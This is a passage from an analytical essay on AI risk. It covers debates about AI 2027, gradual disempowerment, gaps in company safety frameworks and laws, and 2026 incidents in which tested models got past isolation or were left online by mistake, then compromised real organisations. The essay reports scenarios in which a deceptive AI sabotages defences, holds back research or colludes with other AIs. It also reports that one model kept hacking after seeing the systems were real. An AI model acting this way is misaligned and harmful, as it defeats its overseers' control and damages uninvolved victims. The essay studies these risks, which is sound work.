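Kokotajlo (2025) replied within a day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He pointed out that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so a personal AI adviser would be no more trustworthy than the AI doing the persuading. He agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but he expected the leading company's AI to have used its head start to absorb its rivals or drive them out of business. The same AI would then be planning the attack and designing the filters and vaccines against it, and could design them badly on purpose.

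An AI that builds both the virus filters and the secure software among Buterin's defences could disable them together, even though the two have little in common. Having more AI companies would not necessarily solve this. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, commented that they would all train their models with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden added that several untrustworthy superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

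Tom Davidson, Finnveden's co-author on AI-enabled coups, doubted that an AI could sabotage so much research unnoticed. He argued that OpenBrain's employees, who do not want to die, could ask both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defences. If the AI's list lacked a good idea that the experts had found, the employees would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it to stop holding back.

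Kokotajlo answered by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Many people would like OpenAI to adopt rules that prevent it from gaining unaccountable power. In his view, OpenAI does not pursue the most effective ones, but nobody takes this as proof of evil intent. An AI could likewise run many showy defence projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Finnveden objected that a company has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

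Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a six-month lag would matter. Kokotajlo thought that trustworthy AIs six months behind would probably lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thought six months would matter little, because taking over and installing physical defences would both take years.

People may never build a defence, even if it is feasible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, asked why no company had an AI ready to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions when the first cases appeared. This is a fair objection to Buterin's argument, which relies mostly on what people could do.

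Kokotajlo conceded that a messy war was easier to imagine than the clean kill in the story, and that his team had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He also agreed that slower progress would leave more room for defences. But he still thought humanity's prospects were grim once a company and the US government trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

So the defences help most in futures where people outside the leading company have capable AI of their own. Buterin concludes that hostility to open-weight models is becoming more dangerous, because it helps one developer get far ahead of everyone who might resist it. Kokotajlo agreed, although his own scenario leaves out open-weight models. He challenged Buterin, and later Dickson, to write an alternative scenario. The commentator shanzson took up the idea in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a scenario in the spirit of Buterin's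 response. It takes the view that *AI 2027* may underestimate people's ability to coordinate.

### Two slow catastrophes

In *AI 2027*, the public has only a few years to react. A catastrophe that takes decades leaves far more time for strikes, elections and new laws, so a gradual scenario needs an explanation of why none of them works.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Faked images and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three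 continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars while each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others.

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require such a shock. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off taxes on AI profits to today's oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. In the milder version, people live well but no longer decide anything important. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can no longer afford necessities.

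In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds both accounts implausible. He says they include feedback that reinforces the risk but none that checks it. An example of the missing kind is that rising unemployment might lead voters to demand limits on automation. Jedlička thinks both papers treat people as onlookers while technology drives events, and he describes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome.

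### Jedlička's mechanisms

People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Expectations about AI can likewise help bring about the expected outcome, or provoke people into preventing it. Jedlička notes that when companies lay off staff, whether the public blames AI matters more than whether AI was the cause.

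Shared beliefs can lead people to organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–1812, and rural rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička admits such revolts often had little lasting effect, but thinks today's threatened workers, many of them skilled professionals, may organise better. He also expects "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, to organise to defend it against "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or their independence. Each group would define itself against the other.

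Early decisions can be hard to undo, an effect economists call lock-in. In 1846, the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of track, and the choice shaped the network from then on. Decisions about training data or the release of model weights could have similarly lasting effects on later AI systems.

Countries also differ in how they absorb new technology. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, China's Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules. AI will therefore spread at different speeds, and Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", the phrase Kulveit and colleagues use.

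The last two mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička cites a study in which children became attached within days to robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with AI companions may later defend AI. Others may feel that the same systems limit their freedom and try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

Several of these mechanisms could make things worse. Lock-in can preserve a bad arrangement as easily as a good one, and attachment to AI would give it more defenders. Adding all the mechanisms to a scenario would widen the range of outcomes without necessarily lowering the risk, and Jedlička claims only the wider range. He acknowledges having no systematic procedure for building scenarios from his mechanisms, and a scenario writer would still have to work out when a protest succeeds.

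### What the two papers say about resistance

Both papers discuss resistance at more length than Jedlička's criticism suggests. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They explain why each of the obvious responses may fall short.

| Response | Why it may fall short |
|---|---|
| Strikes and boycotts | Employers can use AI instead, and consumers control a shrinking share of spending |
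| Protest and revolution | AI surveillance and autonomous weapons let a state stop unrest early, without soldiers who might refuse orders |
| Learning to recognise manipulation | AI creates new forms of it faster than societies adapt |
| Taxing AI to support citizens | People come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them |
| Legal limits on AI | Companies have strong incentives to evade them, and countries that hold back fall behind |

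They still believe people can intervene now. They recommend human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue, but expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

Kasirzadeh also includes resistance. When citizens oppose surveillance, governments respond with more of it. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and the riots after the blackout add to the chaos. Her diagram of the growing risk has a zigzag line to allow for temporary recoveries, and in a footnote she asks how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. She also divides the world into an American and a Chinese bloc, so AI does not spread uniformly in her account. Jedlička is therefore wrong to say that she considers only reinforcing feedback, although he is right about her story of 2040, in which the reactions she describes either fail or make matters worse.

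Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and the dispute is over whether their reasons for expecting it to fail are good. That depends largely on when people would resist. They include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Workers would have the most power to strike while their pay was rising, when they had little reason to. By the time they had a reason, employers could manage without them. This is a strong argument if people respond only to harm they have already suffered.

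Jedlička's best answer is that people also respond to harm they expect. American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike, while studios still needed writers. If enough groups make such demands early, they could win laws and contracts before losing their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the pressure to evade such rules grows with the money at stake. Neither side has shown how long the rules would last.

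Employees of AI companies face the same problem but have less time. They can slow a dangerous project only while the company needs them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers lose that power as AI takes over their work. A scenario in which they had a collective say a year earlier might end differently.

### When reactions add to the danger

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of superintelligence begin to redirect AI development. This could happen well before superintelligence arrives. Fear might lead governments to stop the research, in which case the prediction of superintelligence would have kept itself from coming true.

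The expectation that superintelligence is near can also speed up AI development. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing its lead. The scenario therefore does include a social reaction to approaching superintelligence, but that reaction increases the risk.

Public anger can backfire too. Jedlička writes that a government may suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, which could delay change for decades. That government would also have a new reason to buy the surveillance systems that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Even a successful campaign could do harm. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, but he sees military-linked developers as the main source of risk and expects them to push for an exemption. If they got one, the treaty might restrain everyone except them.

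AI Futures Project's later story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* shows that scenario writers can include such reactions without losing detail. In it, deaths linked to an AI model turn months of anger over unemployment and suicide into protests in several American states. The developer withdraws the model. Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for security testing, and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. The law has long been under debate, but passes only after the deaths. This is close to the "warning shot" that Carlsmith counted on and Soares doubted.

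### The reactions so far

Real reactions up to 2026 allow a limited check on scenarios in which hardly anyone resists. Jedlička lists hunger strikes against the development of more powerful AI, attempts to sabotage models by planting bad training data, and strikes and union bargaining over the use of AI. He also cites surveys showing that the public is divided. Governments have also begun to respond, with the White House's review framework and the planned talks between Washington and Beijing. A scenario set in these years that showed no reaction would be inaccurate.

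But the reactions have been modest. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. These events also don't test the main claim of Kulveit and colleagues, because companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers. A better test will come in the first industries where AI can do nearly all the work. The case for gradual disempowerment will be weaker if strikes and campaigns there still win rules that employers obey, and stronger if employers carry on without the strikers.

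## Exclusions written into company safety frameworks and laws

When an AI company's safety policy or a law leaves out a danger, there may be nobody responsible for dealing with it. An omission from a scenario is easier to remedy, because readers can turn to another scenario.

Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks the company tracks and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and built it on "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model passes a capability threshold. Under this design, if a company has not set a threshold for a risk, no test result for that risk can trigger the safeguards.

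### What twelve frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It uses 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores range from 0% for a criterion the company never mentions to 100% for one it fulfils to the highest standard, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

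The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, with 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, with 8%.

Nine of the twelve companies track only two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Only Google DeepMind covers all four.

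| What the auditors looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Reasons for leaving risks out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% |
| A process for discovering new kinds of risk | All twelve score between 0 and 10% |
| Concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways | Only Meta and xAI publish any |
| Attention to changes outside the company, such as more capable attackers | Google DeepMind scores 50%, Meta 25%, the others 10% or less |
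| Monitoring for new risks after release | Nine companies score 10% or less |

Most AI developers had not promised to search for unfamiliar risks or to watch for them after release, both of which nuclear engineers do. Amazon and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, come closest to promising a search. They say that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, may reveal new risks.

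Meta's threat scenarios include detail that the others lack. In one, an AI system breaks into a fully updated and well-defended company network without human help, to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets. xAI lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Scenarios like these let outsiders see which attackers and steps the company considered and which it left out. But a company can describe a threat well and still do little about it. xAI, for example, had the lowest score for treating risks, at 5%.

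### The reasons companies give

Cohere is unusually frank about excluding radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the risk that a model acts autonomously or copies itself. It leaves them out because, in its view, studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen or well-developed methods for testing it.

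Cohere's complaint is about the research and leaves open how large the danger is. It has a point about thresholds, because a company can't run a test that nobody has designed. But it could still have tried a pessimistic figure, as in the bounding analyses that Drouin and colleagues recommend. If Cohere thinks its own models are too weak to act autonomously, that would be a better reason for the exclusion, and outsiders could check it. Cohere earned the highest mark for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, but it can rank only the risks it includes.

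Other companies have handled immature research differently. Anthropic's 2025 policy also left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough, but it put cyberattacks on a watch list, with regular assessments and no fixed threshold. Google DeepMind sets capability levels for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend), though it calls them exploratory and declines to say how much of this risk it would accept. Even a provisional entry like this is something staff can test and critics can dispute.

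OpenAI and Meta publish general criteria for including a risk. Between them, the two companies require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Stelling and colleagues object that neither company explains how the excluded risks fail these criteria. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might count as irremediable, since they think it could be permanent, but it probably wouldn't count as measurable. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI rejected it for that reason or never considered it.

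Anthropic made a similar exclusion in the first version of its policy. It explained in a footnote that it meant direct damage, and that harm from broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part was important but outside the document's scope.

### How far to trust the scores

The audit covers published promises, so a company that breaks detailed promises scores well, and careful staff can't raise the score of a company with a thin document. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework promised to share such results. They also score whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company could set its danger thresholds far too high without losing points.

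The choice of documents affects the ranking. Meta finishes just ahead of Google DeepMind here, 21% to 20%, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research and other evidence beyond the framework, put Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. The auditors disclose this, but if readers discount G42 for that reason, only two companies remain that offer more than a token explanation of what they exclude.

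The scores are low partly because the auditors compare a young industry with industries that have decades of experience. Their fairest comparison is between the companies themselves. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

An audit of frameworks also misses developers that have none. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so when the auditors wrote. DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. Both companies make some of the strongest open-weight models.

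The frameworks also keep changing. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic rewrote completely in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible correction from a weaker promise. Anthropic does keep such a log, which records how the company's security standard stopped covering one group of people.

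### The insiders Anthropic stopped guarding against

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights once the model could either give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons to people with only basic technical training, or do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

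Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must stop from stealing model weights: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with standard techniques. The standard does not have to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic says it excludes them because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

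This is a good example of a declared exclusion because it names the actors, gives a reason and links that reason to a test the model could fail. But it accounts only for what the thieves would do with the model themselves. A state that stole the weights might also leak or sell them. If they then circulated widely, the model would in effect be open-weight, available to the people the standard was supposed to keep out.

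Before version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly expert spies on its staff. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the policy applies it to anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, whatever their skill. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

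The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasoning. In the weapons scenarios, the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals) than from theft. Anthropic also thought that too few employees could steal a model for this to affect the risk much. In the research scenarios, the main danger was that the AI would sabotage the company from within, which it could do without anyone stealing it.

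Outside critics disagreed and disliked the timing. About a week after relaxing the standard, Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place, which raised the suspicion that it could not meet the old standard. The company may have had temporary measures that satisfied it, but outsiders could not check.

The critics mainly objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many people the exclusion covered. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights, and if the phrase is read broadly, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. The risk of theft depends heavily on that number. If, for illustration, each person with access had a 1-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 0.7% with 75 such people and about 22% with 2,500.

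They also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against groups that aren't excluded. Criminal hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its employees may not be secure against organised crime either. They also pointed out that a careless or hostile rival could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, a risk that Anthropic's argument about internal sabotage doesn't cover.

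Anthropic's argument is reasonable for weapons. Anyone can copy a jailbreak from the internet, while an employee who stole the model's weights would have to spread them before thousands of people could use them. One of the critics had some sympathy with this part of the argument. The argument is much weaker for automated research, because a single well-equipped thief could do most of the damage alone.

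### Does a data centre's owner count as an insider?

Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centres. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this breaches the company's own policy. In that policy, Anthropic commits to protecting against corporate espionage teams, which he takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. With an executive's support, such a team could get physical access to the machines that hold the model weights.

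A member of Anthropic's staff replied that this threat was out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and said the May 2025 change had excluded such insiders. Habryka thought the term meant only Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He had assumed the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the wider definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. The staff member doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

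He also said he had always taken the exclusion to cover people authorised to use the weights themselves, and could not explain why the policy refers to access to systems. Habryka answered that on this reading the exclusion did not cover data-centre staff without that authorisation, so Anthropic had still promised to keep them out.

They might not be able to take anything. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff can't reach customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He thought a theft of this kind was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year at about 6%.

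Two people who knew the document well disagreed about whether it covered the owners of the data centers where the models run. A list of excluded actors therefore needs to define them as well as name them. The staff member concluded instead that a policy probably should not go into so much detail so far in advance.

### Who the current policy covers

Anthropic has since moved in that direction. The version in force from July 2026 no longer lists groups that are in or out of scope. Instead, for each of four thresholds, it sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the people or systems that might cause harm. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic describes its own plans separately. It does so because it believes that if one developer paused while others moved ahead quickly, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moves.

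| Threshold | Who the industry should guard against | What Anthropic itself plans |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals, small teams and opportunistic thieves | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to design new ones | Well-resourced teams | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers |
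| AI with wide access could sabotage its developer or a government | The AI systems themselves | Report on their behaviour and on how it monitors them |
| AI automates top-level research | Top-tier states, employees with full access, and AI systems | Research much stronger security, log all critical AI development work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour |

The last row includes insiders again. Anthropic recommends that by then developers should restrict every employee who could misuse the AI, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe in their work on coups. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Its plan to search its logs covers insiders in general and does not mention the chief executive.

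In the same row, Anthropic makes an exception for rivals. Companies that accept a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. The espionage teams that worried Habryka could then fall outside the policy's scope, this time through an explicit exception.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons and listed cyberattacks as a risk to watch, but the four current thresholds mention none of these. Anthropic says the policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that it deals with legal requirements in other documents, so it may cover these risks there. The research threshold applies in principle to energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research, because it expects AI systems to be strongest there and finds that field easier to assess.

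The new policy does handle omissions better than the old one. Anthropic must publish a report on its risks every three to six months and explain in each one how it decided which threats to assess. A reader who finds a threat missing can then at least check the omission against the company's own rule.

### What the laws leave out

Some governments now require safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one that also covers models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, although what counts as a violation is unclear. This gives companies a reason to promise less, so a narrow framework may reflect legal caution more than the company's view of the risks.

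SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
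- evade the control of its developer or user.

This wording excludes a good deal even before the law's explicit exceptions apply. A criminal gang that directs an AI system step by step through an attack on a hospital network seems to fall outside it, because humans are overseeing the attack. The harms that Kasirzadeh describes also seem to fall outside it, because they accumulate through slow social change rather than a single incident. Legislators need an event that a court can attribute to someone.

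The law makes three exceptions. The first is for information the public can already get elsewhere in substantially similar form. The second is for harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. The third is for lawful activity of the federal government.

The first two are judgements about how much the model adds, similar to the "net new" criterion in company frameworks. They make sense for a single model, because a developer should not have to answer for a fact found in any chemistry textbook. But the result depends on what the developer may compare its model with. If every company could compare its model with its rivals' models, each could say that its own added almost nothing, and no company would have to count the risk that all of them created together.

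California closed this loophole for information by requiring that the other source not be an AI model of the same general kind. Anthropic did something similar in version 2.2 by comparing its models with what people could find online in 2023. But in the same document, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

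The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An incident that killed 60 people and did little other damage would have counted under California's law but not under New York's bill. If another person did the harm, the bill held the developer responsible only if its conduct was a substantial factor and the harm was both foreseeable and reasonably preventable. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

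These numerical limits partly reflect legislators' decision that smaller disasters did not justify this kind of law. They don't mean that an accident with 40 deaths is unlikely or acceptable, and other laws may still apply to it.

### When a legislature lacks the power

California excepts the federal government for a different reason, which is that American states generally can't regulate what it does. The exception doesn't reflect a judgment about whether federal use of AI is safe. It may be broader than it needed to be, since SB 53 regulates developers. California could perhaps have asked developers to assess the risks of selling to federal agencies without telling those agencies what to do.

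The European Union's AI Act similarly does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. A targeting system built only for an army is therefore exempt, but a general-purpose model that a company sells to both armies and hospitals still has to meet the Act's requirements.

The EU asks developers to consider a wider range of risks than California does. They can show compliance with the Act by following its Code of Practice, under which signatories must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyberattacks, including those directed by humans. Signatories must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and write scenarios for each risk they identify.

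The code requires developers to say which threat actors their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. As written, it requires much of what SaferAI found missing. But a developer could meet these duties with a superficial search, and the final list would still depend on what its staff thought of.

Someone who thinks a legislature excluded a risk because it underestimated it can challenge the exclusion with evidence, for example that a model assembles scattered public facts into something far more useful than any of its sources. Evidence doesn't help when the legislature lacks authority, as California does over the Pentagon. In that case the question is whether Congress, the courts or, in Europe, the national governments have rules of their own. This gap is large for anyone who takes *AI 2027* seriously, because the president's decision to back OpenBrain and the military's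 decision to take humans out of the loop would probably both count as lawful federal activity. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without assessing either.

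## What events showed about earlier scenarios

People can only argue about whether an exclusion matters until something goes wrong and they can compare the event with what a scenario or policy contained. That comparison can easily be unfair, because anyone who knows the outcome can find some detail that an earlier text left out.

### How to check a scenario after the event

To check a scenario against a later event, a reviewer first finds the version that existed before the event, because authors often revise a document in response to what happened. Anthropic's policy in force from July 2026, for example, can't show what the company had foreseen about an incident in May. The reviewer then uses investigations of the event, rather than the scenario, to list the actors and conditions that mattered. Each one is *present* if it affects the course of the scenario, *mentioned* if it appears but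 changes nothing, and *absent* if it doesn't appear. An absence is a fault only if including the item would have changed the outcome or someone's decision.

Whether earlier scenarios included an event depends heavily on how broadly the event is worded. "A disease spreads" is so broad that every pandemic plan includes it, while "a coronavirus from Wuhan arrives in January 2020" is so specific that none does. A fair wording is one that somebody could have acted on beforehand, such as "a new virus other than influenza spreads as widely as influenza".

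Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable than it was once the outcome is known. Anyone checking an earlier scenario for omissions therefore needs evidence from before the event that the missing item could have been included, such as a warning, a similar case or another organisation's preparations.

Choosing only striking failures also makes every plan look as if it overlooked important dangers, because dangers that planners handled well rarely become disasters. It is better to choose cases by a rule set in advance, such as every incident above a certain size in a given year, and to count what the plans got right.

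### The pandemic Britain did not plan for

Britain's failure to plan properly for Covid-19 is unusually well documented because the public inquiry could compel people to hand over documents and testify. Its chair, Hallett (2024), concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The official risk assessments contained two infectious disease scenarios, each a "reasonable worst case", meaning a severe but plausible version of the danger.

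| Assessment | Deaths from an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The assessments covered pandemic influenza and a small outbreak of a new disease. They did not cover a coronavirus pandemic, which combined the two: a new disease, other than influenza, that spread as widely as pandemic influenza.

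Officials had reasons for this. Experts across the West considered influenza the greatest threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. A 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or about 26% over a decade. For the other scenario, officials used data from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, although their expert committee had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or severity of anything beyond that. They also assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that it was unreasonable to plan for everything and that her staff realistically lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios.

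The influenza scenario also left out defences. Officials stated in the assessments that the death figures did not allow for countermeasures, but planners came to treat the deaths as largely unavoidable. The government's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. In the 2019 scenario for other diseases, by contrast, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would contain a small outbreak, so they did not plan tracing for a large one.

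Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that the failure to plan for prevention was a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for failing to have it re-examined. But Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed in part with him about prevention.

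These gaps limited the country's preparations. England's new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Nobody had built a system to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale, and the Treasury had no plan for an economy in which most people stayed at home. When the pandemic came, ministers effectively abandoned the 2011 strategy and improvised a response, including a lockdown that nobody had planned.

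Several government departments and witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already shown the danger. Her evidence includes Exercise Alice, in which officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in February 2016. They discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people the year before and drew up 12 actions, including planning for more testing. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone and never completed its briefing on South Korea. In 2018 the World Health Organization listed MERS and SARS among its research priorities, along with "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection. South Korea and Taiwan had learned from their own outbreaks and were able to expand testing quickly in 2020.

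This is good evidence that officials could have included a coronavirus pandemic, but it's less clear that doing so would have changed much. Exercise Alice presented them with a large coronavirus outbreak, and they did not follow through. Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, found that health and social care lacked the capacity to expand even in an influenza pandemic, the only kind officials had planned for.

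### AI systems that reached outside their tests

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models had entered the systems of real organisations during tests. The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking abilities in July, with reduced safeguards. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. A model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

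Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models had also reached other outside organisations and that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company traced the behaviour back to May and concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

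The other cases happened during tests run by Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates models for AI developers. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised real systems. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left the test machines connected to the internet although the models had been told they were offline. Google later disclosed a case from May, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

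| Developer | Who ran the test | Who was affected outside | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face and others | The models could not get past the isolation |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Three organisations | The test machines were offline |
| Google | Irregular | Three companies | The test machines were offline |
| Meta | Irregular | An outside company | The test machines were offline |
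| OpenAI | Irregular | Owners of real systems | The test machines were offline |

In OpenAI's own test, the models overcame a barrier. In Irregular's tests, the barrier was missing, and the models generally mistook the real computers for part of the exercise. They differed in what they did next. Google says its model stopped in all three cases, but in the first of Anthropic's three incidents, a model saw evidence in four separate runs that the system was real and continued each time.

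*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers all of its cases a single issue. Grouping them makes sense for finding the cause, but not for counting the victims. It also means that the four developers' tests were not independent. An analyst who treated each company's precautions as separate would have underestimated the chance of several failing together, as happens with safeguards that a single fault can disable.

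The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, and found that six had compromised real organisations. At that rate, about one in 23,500, the risk would look negligible in any single test, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect some compromises. Irregular published no total, so nobody can calculate a rate across all its clients.

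The public record is also incomplete. Irregular notified the developers in late July, but they disclosed their cases separately over the following weeks. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. A list of victims made that day would have omitted the three companies Google disclosed later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of the two months in which the behaviour developed.

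### What earlier texts had foreseen

Three features of these incidents were specific enough to plan for: a model does harm during testing, an evaluation contractor is the weak point, and the victims have no connection to the test. The table shows whether *AI 2027*, as published in April 2025, included each of these features, and whether it included loss of control in general.

| Element | Result | Basis |
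|---|---|---|
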